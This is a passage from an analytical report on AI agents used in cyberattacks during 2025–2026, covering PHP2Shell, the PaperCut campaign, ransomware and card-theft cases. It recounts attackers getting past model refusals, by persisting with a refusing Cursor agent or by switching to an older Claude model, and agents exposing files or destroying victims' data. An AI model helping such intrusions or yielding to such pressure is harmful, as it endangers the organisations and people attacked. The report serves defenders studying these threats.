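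But a company that first applies in the middle of an attack may get approval too late. Large, well-known organisations are also easier to vet than a small charity or a lone volunteer who maintains widely used software. Delangue wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and a scheme that approves applicants one at a time can't easily provide that.

Trusted access also doesn't solve the privacy problem. Hugging Face's log contained details of stolen credentials, and sending it to a provider would have put those details on another company's computers during a security crisis. Some organisations have legal or contractual reasons not to share such data at all.

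The OpenCode breach suggests another risk. A thief who steals the key to a trusted account could get a model that refuses much less than the one ordinary accounts use, with its normal guardrails. Providers could reduce this risk by tying each trusted account to particular computers and watching for sudden changes in its use. Approved companies would also have to avoid leaving these keys in old systems they are about to shut down.

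Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. This avoids both the refusals and the privacy problem, but it requires suitable hardware and somebody who can operate the model under pressure, which many small organisations don't have. They could hire a security firm that keeps such a model ready, but they would need to arrange this in advance too.

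## The PHP2Shell flaws and the race to patch

Defenders with access to a capable model can look for flaws before attackers find them. In August 2026, researchers used one to examine the web programming language PHP and found a way for a stranger to run commands on other people's web servers. When the news came out in October under the name PHP2Shell, dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline while they dealt with the problem.

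PHP code runs on the web server, where it fetches a page's content, puts the page together and sends it to the visitor's browser. WordPress and Drupal, two popular systems for building websites, depend on PHP. The two flaws were in PHP itself, so, as The Hacker News points out, even a site whose own code was secure could be open to attack. The attacker didn't need an account on the site. In principle, an attacker could use the flaws to copy a customer database, alter pages or leave a web shell like the ones the Cairn agents planted.

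An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, though an attacker could not necessarily break into all of them. The risk was highest on servers that connect PHP to Apache, a common web server program, in one particular way.

### Who found the flaws

In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) traces the discovery to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cyber models. According to OpenAI's statement *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one critical flaw. The Google-owned security company Wiz independently found and reported both flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

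In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) called PHP2Shell one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. According to OpenAI, Calif's researchers used the model to find the flaws and PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, though the headline credits only AI.

Press accounts differ on how old the flaws were. Lake described them as a decade old. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Both could be right if the faulty code was ten years old and somebody first noticed a symptom two years ago. In that case, the model's main contribution was to show how dangerous a known bug was, which is still valuable because developers tend to postpone fixing bugs that look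 harmless.

Two teams found the same flaws independently, which is a reason to worry that such flaws may not stay secret for long. Attackers can use similar models, and nobody else would know if they had found the flaws first.

### The leak and the emergency patches

OpenAI, Wiz, PHP's maintainers and others worked on the problem in secret for about two months. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections before the announcement. The group planned to publish on 22 October, but details leaked on 20 October, and PHP's maintainers released the patches the next afternoon.

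The leak moved the announcement forward by only a day, but it gave attackers a head start. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were released. Before the release, website owners who had heard the news could do little except rely on a filter or shut their sites down.

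A short leak probably matters more than it used to. Krazit explains that the companies wanted to release the patches and the details together because current models can produce exploits for new flaws quickly. If a model can work from a hint, even a vague leak may be enough for it to produce an exploit.

OpenAI used its experience with PHP to draw up a five-stage plan for disclosing flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that under this plan a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That is sensible, since they know the software best, but the choice is difficult because each company they tell in advance can protect its customers sooner but might also leak the flaw.

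On 23 October, PHP's maintainers warned of a separate flaw that affects only sites with an unusual configuration. They told site owners to switch off the feature involved and left the fix for the regular release on 19 November rather than issuing an emergency update.

### From attempts to break-ins

For several days it was unclear whether anyone had broken in. On 21 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had not seen exploitation. The next day, officials in several countries still had no confirmed break-ins. Through that week and into the weekend, experts played down the risk of mass exploitation because there was no workable public exploit (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

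The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both announced early on that attackers had successfully exploited the flaws, then withdrew the claim, Greig notes. Palo Alto's Unit 42 had seen an attack on a European government agency that ran a vulnerable PHP application. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Unit 42 as later admitting that it could not confirm the attacker had got in through these flaws. Because so many sites run PHP, many unrelated break-ins will happen on servers that also have the PHP2Shell flaws.

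Better evidence came from Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity and runs honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 24 October three of his honeypots recorded 35 commands that intruders had started. This proved that at least one of the flaws worked in practice. The intruders then tried to contact outside servers, but Karimi's report shows no malware download. He warned that his servers' setup favours the attack, so the result doesn't indicate how often it would work elsewhere.

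CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them. When Greig asked, a CISA spokesperson pointed to the catalogue's rules, which count failed attempts as active exploitation. The listing therefore did not confirm any break-ins, though many readers thought it did. CISA named no victims and did not describe its evidence. The attempts of 21 October would also have qualified under the rules, so CISA had presumably not yet verified them itself when it said it had seen none.

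The largest public claim of damage is 25 servers, a small number for a flaw in so much of the web. On the day of CISA's order, the Israeli security company Dream said that attackers had used PHP2Shell in a chain of exploits to take full control of the servers, including some with links to the US government. Corvin (2026) appears to describe the same case in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, but counts 24 compromised firewalls, gives targets in four countries and attributes the attack to hackers linked to China. OffSeq, which collects reports of security threats, lists Palo Alto Networks devices among those compromised.

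Nobody has published a reliable total. The true number is surely higher than 25, because many small businesses would not notice an intruder. Mass exploitation usually leaves obvious signs, such as thousands of sites with the same malware, but researchers had not seen such signs by late October. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reports that the security community faced more scrutiny because the threat was slow to materialise.

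Some of that criticism is unfair. The warnings persuaded people to patch, filter traffic and take sites offline, which may have prevented some of the attacks that critics later pointed out had not happened. The flaws were also harder to exploit than the first alarms suggested. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed to the absence of those attacks.

### Did AI agents carry out the attacks?

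No public evidence so far shows AI agents exploiting PHP2Shell. Somebody may have used a model to write an exploit, but the commands on Karimi's honeypots could equally have come from an ordinary script.

Agents may well have played little part. Once an exploit works reliably, a simple program can try it on millions of servers for almost no money. If an agent cost $4.17 per target, as in the 1,200-site campaign, using agents to try the exploit on the roughly 32 million PHP services still unpatched on 27 October would cost more than $130 million. Agents are more useful for writing the exploit before the scan and for choosing which compromised servers to steal from afterwards.

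An earlier campaign used AI in roughly this way. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who scanned millions of targets for React2Shell, a flaw in another widely used web technology, and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw, another harness, for support. An automated pipeline found victims, scored them and collected their secrets, and the attacker then concentrated on the valuable victims.

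### How quickly attackers and owners moved

React2Shell also spread much faster than PHP2Shell. React's developers disclosed it with patches on 3 December 2025, and working exploit code appeared the next day. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), two groups that CrowdStrike links to China were attacking within 24 hours. CrowdStrike's threat hunters investigated signs of attack at more than 80 victims in the first four days. So the time defenders have depends heavily on how easy the flaw is to exploit, even when attackers have access to AI in both cases.

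The same article cites CrowdStrike's finding that in 88% of cases in the first half of 2026, attackers began using a public exploit less than 48 hours after its code was published. That publication may come days or months after the flaw itself becomes public. The figure also presumably leaves out exploits that attackers never used, so it doesn't mean that 88% of all flaws are attacked within two days.

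Website owners were much slower. The search engine Censys counted 42 million PHP services reachable from the internet. Greig reports that owners had patched more than 10 million of them by 27 October, or about 24% in six days. At least three-quarters of the services must therefore still have been unpatched after the first 48 hours.

A simple model gives an idea of how long the rest might take. If the owners of unpatched services keep updating at a constant rate k per day, the share still unpatched after t days is

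u(t) = e^(−kt).

With u(6) = 32/42, k is about 0.045. At that rate, half of the services would remain unpatched after 15 days and a tenth after 51 days, in mid-December. This is probably optimistic, because the most careful owners patch first. In a summary written before PHP's November release, OffSeq still described millions of servers as vulnerable. But filters protect some unpatched servers from the attack, so the model overstates how many an attacker could enter.

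| Interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| React2Shell: disclosure to first attacks | Within 24 hours | SiliconANGLE |
| Public exploit code to use by attackers, January to June 2026 | Under 48 hours in 88% of cases | SiliconANGLE |
| PHP2Shell: private work on the flaws before the patches | About two months | OpenAI |
| PHP2Shell: leak to patches | One day | The Hacker News |
| PHP2Shell: patches to the first well-documented success | Three days | Constantin |
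| PHP2Shell: patches to installation on 24% of services | Six days | Greig |
| The separate PHP flaw: warning to scheduled fix | 27 days | The Hacker News |

Large organisations can act quickly because they have staff for it. Justin Timothy, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Alspach that small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most. PHP is also built into products from Cisco and Oracle, whose customers had to wait for fixes from those companies. Some sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them, although OffSeq lists emergency patches for three older branches as well as the supported ones.

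### Testing the asymmetry claim

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI makes old vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit, but defence has "not sped up".

He is clearly right about finding flaws. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber found a critical flaw in the core of WordPress, the first of its kind there in almost a decade. According to *wp2shell* (2026), the search took GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra about ten hours and cost roughly $25 in computing. Exploit brokers, who buy unpublished exploits, pay orders of magnitude more for a flaw like this. The $25 may not include searches that found nothing, but a hundred failed searches at that price would cost only $2,500.

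The evidence on exploiting the flaws is more mixed. Calif's researchers apparently had working exploits within two weeks, which supports Yang. But the patches made the details of the flaws public several days before outsiders had an exploit that clearly worked. Cheap models did not make the flaws easy to exploit on a large scale, at least in the first week.

Yang's claim that defence has not sped up is too broad, because AI has made fixes much faster to write. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, and wrote patches for them. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. That is far more than $25, but it covers everything from search to patch. Maintainers still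 have to review the patches, and a wrong one can break other software.

PHP2Shell also began as a success for defenders. They found the flaws first, with help from AI, and had two months to prepare before attackers heard about them. If a criminal had used the same model to find the flaws, the first warning might have been a wave of break-ins.

Attackers have the advantage mainly because patches take time to install. A defender's model can write a patch in an afternoon, but millions of separate owners must each test and install it before they are protected. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can then look for systems that are still unpatched. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and models are good at that comparison. Faster patching would not stop the many attacks that rely on stolen passwords.

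Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary. He told Lake that an AI running alongside a website might one day apply urgent patches automatically without interrupting normal operations. That could help because many owners delay updates that might break their site. An agent could test the update on a copy first, then undo it if something failed. Agents might also rewrite the oldest sites' code to run on a current version of PHP.

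But an agent with permission to change a live website is a valuable target, since anyone who took control of it could install whatever they liked. One bad update could also break thousands of sites at once. And the owners who patch late today, because they have little money or have forgotten a server exists, are the least likely to set up such an agent.

Hosting companies could avoid much of this because they run the servers for many small sites and can update them together. GoDaddy, one of the largest, is among the more than 100 organisations that signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

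## The campaigns that came before October

Hackers had been using AI agents against real organisations for at least a year before the October reports. Over that year, the agents got better at hacking, and many more kinds of attacker started using them.

### Anthropic's espionage case, 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. In a report of 13 November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the activity to a group backed by the Chinese state that was trying to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic could examine the group's requests itself because the group was using Claude models as well as Claude Code.

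Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Its tasks included writing exploit code, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside the First Alleged AI-Orchestrated Espionage Campaign* (2025). People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

The percentage is hard to interpret because it weights all actions equally, and the person's few decisions, such as which ministry to attack, may have mattered more than the agent's many actions.

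Some security experts doubted Anthropic's whole account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names Dan Tentler, a security company founder, among the sceptics. He found it hard to believe that attackers got such good work out of models that often frustrated everybody else. Enterprise Security Tech asked whether the story was "AI panic" that drew attention away from Anthropic's failure to control its own model. Outsiders could verify little of the account because Anthropic did not publish the logs.

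In later cases, researchers at other companies have read logs of agents doing similar work. This makes the general account easier to believe but doesn't confirm the 80–90% figure.

In one of those cases, which followed within weeks, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit Security, which studied material recovered from the campaign, said the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records and used the AI tools from the first reconnaissance through the analysis of the data.

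### knaithe, whose agent broke into nothing

In July 2026, news emerged that a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe had delegated almost all of the work to an AI agent. Unit 42 traced the hacker to Zhuhai, China. The agent ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and received instructions through the messaging service Telegram.

Unit 42 reconstructed one session from 7 May. The agent picked a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 Langflow servers on the internet. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared other products and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n servers it had found in China, checked roughly 40 of those and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attacks on all three failed because the pages it needed required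 a login. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first one.

Unit 42 wrote that the agent had done hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That seems generous, because an ordinary scanning program can check 40 servers quickly too. More impressively, the agent abandoned a dead end and chose a new product on its own. Unit 42 also thought that the attacks had narrowly failed, which is fair in that the same attempts would have worked on servers with weaker settings.

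The confirmed damage came from attacks that knaithe ran by hand. The hacker used ordinary scripts to copy data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers belonging to others. Unit 42 treats these as separate campaigns against different software, so knaithe was not finishing jobs that the agent had started. The most persistent manual attack was on a Malaysian government body, whereas the agent had attacked Chinese servers indiscriminately. Perhaps knaithe did not yet trust the agent with an important target.

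OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates the agent's role. It says the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft, but Unit 42 attributes the theft to the manual campaigns.

The agent also exposed the operation. When knaithe told it to start a file server, it made the hacker's entire home folder public on the internet, including tools, target lists, access keys and its own logs. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

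### Extortionists with a coding assistant

Aur0ra is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that encrypts victims' files and demands money to restore them. It gave its agents a narrower job than knaithe did. Gambit Security found one of the group's servers open to the internet and read 28 chat sessions in which the hackers directed Cursor, a coding harness owned by SpaceX. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

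Published victim counts differ because they measure different things. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*, a Reuters story from late August, covers break-ins aided by Cursor. Reuters identified six of the seven companies, including the Belgian cleaning products maker Christeyns and Bayou Title, a title insurer in Louisiana. Gambit counted ten targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. CloudSEK (2026), a security company that examined the same server, found that the operator had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, with or without AI.

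In the sessions that Gambit studied, the hackers provided the initial access, using stolen login details or an existing connection. The agent then explored the network and tried to gain more privileges. Most of its commands failed at the first attempt, and some tasks never succeeded. The agent refused a handful of requests, but the hackers nearly always got it to continue. Eyal Sela, who leads threat research at Gambit, told Reuters that the agent probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". That would be a useful gain, but far smaller than the one implied by later claims of attacks at dozens of times human speed.

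Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to each break-in, so the evidence does not fully support the claim that the group used Cursor to get into seven companies.

The security company Sophos later described agents that worked more independently. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that they mapped networks, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved between computers with little human direction. They gained control of the administrator accounts at some victims, three of which Aur0ra later named on its leak site. People still carried out the initial break-in and launched the ransomware. The group had started almost entirely with Anthropic's models and then added others. This may have improved its results, or Sophos may have seen more successful sessions than Gambit did.

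CloudSEK used a key from the group's ransomware to read a ransom negotiation that ended in a settlement. The wallet the hackers gave for payment held 7 bitcoin, probably from several victims. CloudSEK did not say whether an AI agent had helped attack the company that paid.

### The PaperCut campaign

Schools and businesses use the program PaperCut to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026, its developer issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, SC Media reports. Two of these flaws, used together, let a stranger run commands on an organisation's print server.

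Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began work on an exploit. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries and territories, at 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. GreyNoise watches for attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, and it had been following one of the attacker's servers since early July. Its timeline shows how little time the whole campaign took:

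| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace and downloads PaperCut's security notice and software |
| 31 August, 16:35 | The attacker builds a test laboratory |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First successful attack on a real server, in Australia |
| 31 August, 19:15 | The target list now excludes 28 countries |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker controls the Australian organisation's network |
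| 1 September, 08:30 | Agents start the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers breached |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

The campaign took 49 hours from the empty workspace to the last break-in, and the attacker got into the first real server in less than four hours. But the attacker did not have to discover the flaws, because PaperCut's notice described them and the patch showed what the developer had changed.

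#### Who did what

The test laboratory was a small imitation of a victim's network, with a vulnerable PaperCut server, a Windows server of the kind that manages staff accounts, and eight invented users. In such a laboratory, an attacker can fail repeatedly without alerting anyone and can practise both the break-in and what follows.

While developing the exploit, the attacker compiled lists of PaperCut servers on the internet. One early list had 1,005 addresses, sorted by country. According to GreyNoise, once the exploit succeeded in the laboratory, hundreds of agents worked through the targets. The agents ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

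In GreyNoise's account, a person prepared the campaign and the agents carried it out. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, makes that division less clear. Blackpoint stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it back to the attacker's machine, where a folder was open to the internet. Some of the notes in it read like an AI assistant's record of its work for a user. One mentions material "requested by user", and another records that the user had interrupted a long scan. AI had helped with the research, the code and the target lists long before the main campaign began.

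The person still set the tasks and stopped work that was taking too long. GreyNoise also records that, 80 minutes after the start, the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue.

Much of the work in the main campaign needed no AI. Blackpoint found ordinary scripts that could attack 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times. A prepared program probably carried out the 11 break-ins in 26 seconds, since a language model would have had little time to reason about each victim. GreyNoise's timeline includes hundreds of remote sessions at that point, which GreyNoise may have counted as hundreds of agents. If so, the number measures how many sessions ran in parallel, not how many independent decisions the model made.

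AI was more useful when something went wrong. On 1 September, the attacker ran the program against 517 targets, and a summary from the same day sorted 291 failures by cause. The next versions of the program addressed particular causes, and the attacker retried only the targets where each fix might make a difference. One fix let the program handle encrypted web connections automatically, and it then finished its work on eight more systems. GreyNoise also saw a bug found and repaired automatically mid-campaign.

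If both files describe the same run, 226 of the 517 targets (44%) did not fail. That is close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 breached servers by the end of the day. Many of the remaining break-ins may therefore have come from the repairs and retries, which a human attacker might have found too tedious to continue.

Blackpoint concluded that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". It found no sign that a model discovered the flaws, chose hundreds of targets and broke into them without human involvement. Blackpoint believed AI mainly reduced the effort needed to keep a familiar kind of attack running.

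#### Victims and outcome

The United States had 98 of the breached servers, Britain 59, and France and Spain 31 each. Nearly half were in education, which GreyNoise put down to PaperCut's customer base. A breach of a print server is serious mainly because it can lead to the rest of the network, and the attacker got much further with some victims than with others:

| Stage reached, according to GreyNoise | All servers | In education |
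|---|---|---|
| Attacker could run commands | 440 | 204 |
| Attacker collected passwords or similar secrets | 280 | 129 |
| Attacker obtained secrets of the operating system or network | 147 | 67 |
| Attacker controlled the whole Windows network | 12 | 7 |

The 12 networks under full control were less than 3% of the total. The count of fully controlled networks may be 13, because the timeline describes one in Australia and none of the 12 is there.

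Defences did not necessarily hold everywhere else. GreyNoise says that the attacker had not followed up on every breach, and that where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. One American high school lost control of its network seven minutes after the break-in. At other victims, the attacker already had secrets that might have led to full control later. But Cloudflare's filter stopped an attack on at least one server, and Blackpoint's files record security software blocking the attacker's tools.

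GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, deploy ransomware, or pass the access on to others. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to warn the victims.

The campaign also hit countries that the attacker had meant to spare. The list of 28 excluded countries began with Russia and China, and criminals in Russia often avoid nearby countries to stay out of trouble with the local police. Yet 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of the excluded countries, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise did not know why. A later note in Blackpoint's files repeats the instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new lists. These four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers and were already on the exclusion list before the main campaign,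 so the attacker may have noticed the mistake and tried to correct it. The agents may have ignored the rule, or one of the many lists may never have been filtered.

### The card thefts of September

On 22 September, Gambit described a hacking campaign against online shops that would soon lead Snorre Fagerland to Cairn. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the hacker launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees, compared with 25 in press accounts. The campaign had begun in July and had affected at least tens of other companies.

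Most of the known theft came from two companies, which lost more than 600,000 unexpired card records. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that about 488,000 of these were American. The hacker also planted code that copies customers' card details as they pay. Sela found it on the sites of five companies, while InternetUA mentions 19 confirmed websites. The counts may differ because one company can run several websites.

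The hacker used three harnesses. Strix searched for weaknesses, Cairn broke in, and Hermes, which knaithe had also used, coordinated the campaign and helped the hacker exploit the access. Cairn ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Hermes ran on Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused the hacker's requests.

Sela describes the campaign as running "almost entirely unattended". That description fits Cairn better than Hermes. The hacker typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes in 260 sessions, or seven or eight per session. Many prompts were as short as "read the vulnerability report and start". In others, the hacker checked details, such as whether planted code on a payment page would stand out. This hacker supervised more closely than the one who attacked 1,200 websites in October, at least after the agents had found a way in.

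Gambit had better evidence about costs than Fagerland did. The hacker bought access to models through OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models. An account record from 25 August showed $7,005.71 spent over four weeks. Three more weeks at about twice the daily volume would bring the total to about $17,500, near the top of Sela's range of $12,000 to $18,000.

The "$25 a company" in the headline is the price of an attempt. In the hacker's own accounts, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46, and the most expensive cost $79.31. If 27 of the 105 projects succeeded, or 26%, the cost per breach is

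$25.46 / 0.26 ≈ $98.

This figure is rough because it applies a success rate from Cairn to scans that were probably Strix runs. It is about twice the estimate for the October campaign, but tiny compared with the value of 600,000 cards.

The agents sometimes did damage that would not have helped the thief. After at least one break-in, an agent's routine for removing traces of the attack destroyed the victim's data. So companies have reason to keep backups out of reach even of intruders who want only card numbers.

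The campaign came to light because the hacker had left a server exposed. Sela's team checked the agents' claims against stolen data on the server and malicious code on live websites, and found that those it could test were accurate. But the hacker had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, so the count of 27 companies is probably too low. Gambit warned victims and worked with Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to shut down the operation's servers. According to InternetUA, Cloudflare said the hacker kept setting up new ones.

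### What had changed by September 2026

In Anthropic's 2025 case, one company supplied both the harness and the model, so it could detect the campaign and close the accounts. A year later, the PaperCut attacker ran a Chinese model in an American harness, and the card thief combined three free harnesses with models from several developers, so no single developer could see the whole of either campaign. Researchers learned of the 2026 cases mostly because someone, or in knaithe's case an agent, had left files open to the internet.

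Anthropic blamed a state-backed group for the earlier campaign, while the summer's cases involved a lone hacker, an extortion gang and a card thief. The summer's cases also had many more victims, but this does not measure how much the agents improved, because 440 print servers with a known flaw are easier targets than the 30 organisations a spy agency might choose.

People still chose the goals and decided what to do with the access. They did less of the work in between, especially finding out why an attempt had failed and preparing the next one. In the spring, knaithe's agent could change plans but not break in, and most of the commands Aur0ra's agent tried failed the first time. By September, agents were getting into dozens of companies within a week. Stronger models are a likely reason, but the hackers were also using better harnesses and had learned to give the agents easier targets.

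The evidence had also improved. In 2025, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account for most of what happened. Since then, three companies have examined Aur0ra's operations and two have examined the PaperCut campaign. Their disagreements over how much the agents did on their own are more informative than a single estimate of 80–90%.

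## What the cases share, and whether such attacks are increasing

Researchers have published enough about ten criminal and espionage campaigns to compare them. The table leaves out the Hugging Face case, in which no outside attacker directed the agents, and the OpenCode case, in which there is little evidence that an agent was involved. The entries on skill are judgements based on what each operator did.

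| Case | Operator's apparent skill | Harness | Model | What people did | Scale | Known harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage case, September 2025 | High | Claude Code | Claude | Chose targets, approved key steps | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins | Anthropic noticed misuse of its service |
| Mexican government, from December 2025 | Unclear | Claude Code | GPT-4.1; unclear in Claude Code | Unclear | Nine government bodies | Hundreds of millions of citizen records | Gambit studied recovered material |
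| knaithe, May 2026 | Moderate | Hermes | DeepSeek | Gave one instruction | About 40 servers checked closely | None by the agent | The agent exposed the hacker's files |
| Aur0ra, summer 2026 | Moderate to high | Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5, later others | Broke in, directed the agent, launched ransomware | Seven companies with Cursor's help | Encrypted files, at least one ransom settlement | Open server |
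| PaperCut, August to September | Moderate to high | Codex | DeepSeek | Prepared the attack with AI, then launched it | 440 servers | Secrets from 280 servers, control of 12 networks | Sensors and an open folder |
| Card thefts, September | Moderate | Strix, Cairn, Hermes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 | Typed 1,951 prompts | At least 27 companies breached | More than 600,000 cards | Open server |
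| 1,200 websites, from September | Unclear | Cairn, possibly with Claude Code | DeepSeek, possibly Claude | Filtered targets, wrote a short instruction | More than 100 companies breached | No known theft | Open control panels |
| South Korean banks, September to October | Unclear | ARTEX, Claude Code | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Wrote testing instructions; the rest is unclear | At least nine banks and lenders | Records of about 68,000 people | Leaks at the banks, then open folders |
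| VAPOR PANDA, October | High | ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek | Supplied stolen keys, steered the agents | More than 200 targets | Activity inside nine organisations | Exposed control server |
| Payment processors, November | Moderate | Strix, perhaps Cairn | Unclear | Screened and chose targets | 26 companies | 737,793 cards | Open server |

### Public tools and ordinary weaknesses

All ten attackers used a harness that anyone can download or subscribe to. Four used tools made for programmers, and the other six used open-source harnesses, alone or in combination. Attackers used DeepSeek's cheap models in six of the ten cases, all since May 2026.

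The attackers also got in by mostly familiar methods. Aur0ra used stolen logins, the PaperCut attacker used flaws that the developer had just patched, and VAPOR PANDA's operator had keys that their owner had apparently never replaced. The closest to a new discovery was a subtle flaw that the Cairn agents found in a big company's forgotten control panel, which should not have been open to the internet in the first place.

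Most of the attackers also went after many targets within days or weeks. For example, *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used the AI penetration-testing tool ARTEX to target hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access at some of them.

The operators differed most in how much they planned. The PaperCut attacker built a test laboratory, and the November card thief screened 188 merchants to find out who processed their payments. At the other extreme, knaithe let the agent decide which product to attack. Planning seems to have mattered more for profit than the number of targets, since 26 well-chosen companies yielded 737,793 cards while 1,200 shops have yielded no confirmed theft.

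### How much the human still did

The cases fall into four rough grades, ordered from the most human work to the least. A case with several stages gets the grade of the stage where people did the most work. The grades leave out the choice of target, which a person nearly always made.

| Grade | What the human did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke in and used an agent inside the network | Aur0ra; the CyberStrikeAI intrusions that Kaspersky found |
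| 2 | Let agents break in, but steered them or approved steps | Espionage case of 2025; card thefts of September; VAPOR PANDA |
| 3 | Prepared the attack in detail, then let it run | PaperCut; probably the payment processors |
| 4 | Gave a short instruction and left | 1,200 websites; knaithe's agent |

The Mexican and South Korean cases have no grade because the published accounts don't show how often the attacker stepped in. The September card thief's case would be grade 4 if judged only on the break-ins, which Cairn carried out almost unattended.

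The agents in the table did not become steadily more independent over time. knaithe's agent was among the most independent and worked in May, while VAPOR PANDA's operator was still directing the agent in late October, when stronger models were available. How much independence an operator allows seems to depend on the target. A thief who wants card numbers can attack almost any shop and loses little if an agent wastes a day on one, while a spy who wants a particular ministry's mail can't switch to another target and has more to lose from a clumsy agent.

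The evidence of harm is strongest where people stayed involved. Grades 1 and 2 include a ransom settlement, 600,000 stolen cards and the reading of officials' mail, while Grade 4 includes no confirmed theft. Grade 4 has only two cases, so this could easily be chance, and the hacker behind the 1,200-site campaign may have planned to steal later. But the pattern is consistent with the costs, which suggested that agents have made breaking in cheap but have helped much less with the work that follows.

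Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli security company Sygnia, told Reuters a story that supports the same conclusion. An American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return "when we have capacity". If the story is typical, ransomware gangs are limited by how much work their people can do.

### Are models really getting better at hacking?

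Jessica Ji told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common because models had become better at coding, and therefore at hacking, and better at acting on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured both improvements.

To measure skill, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks. It then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Aur0ra started with, the horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

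If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

Small changes in d therefore make a large difference:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
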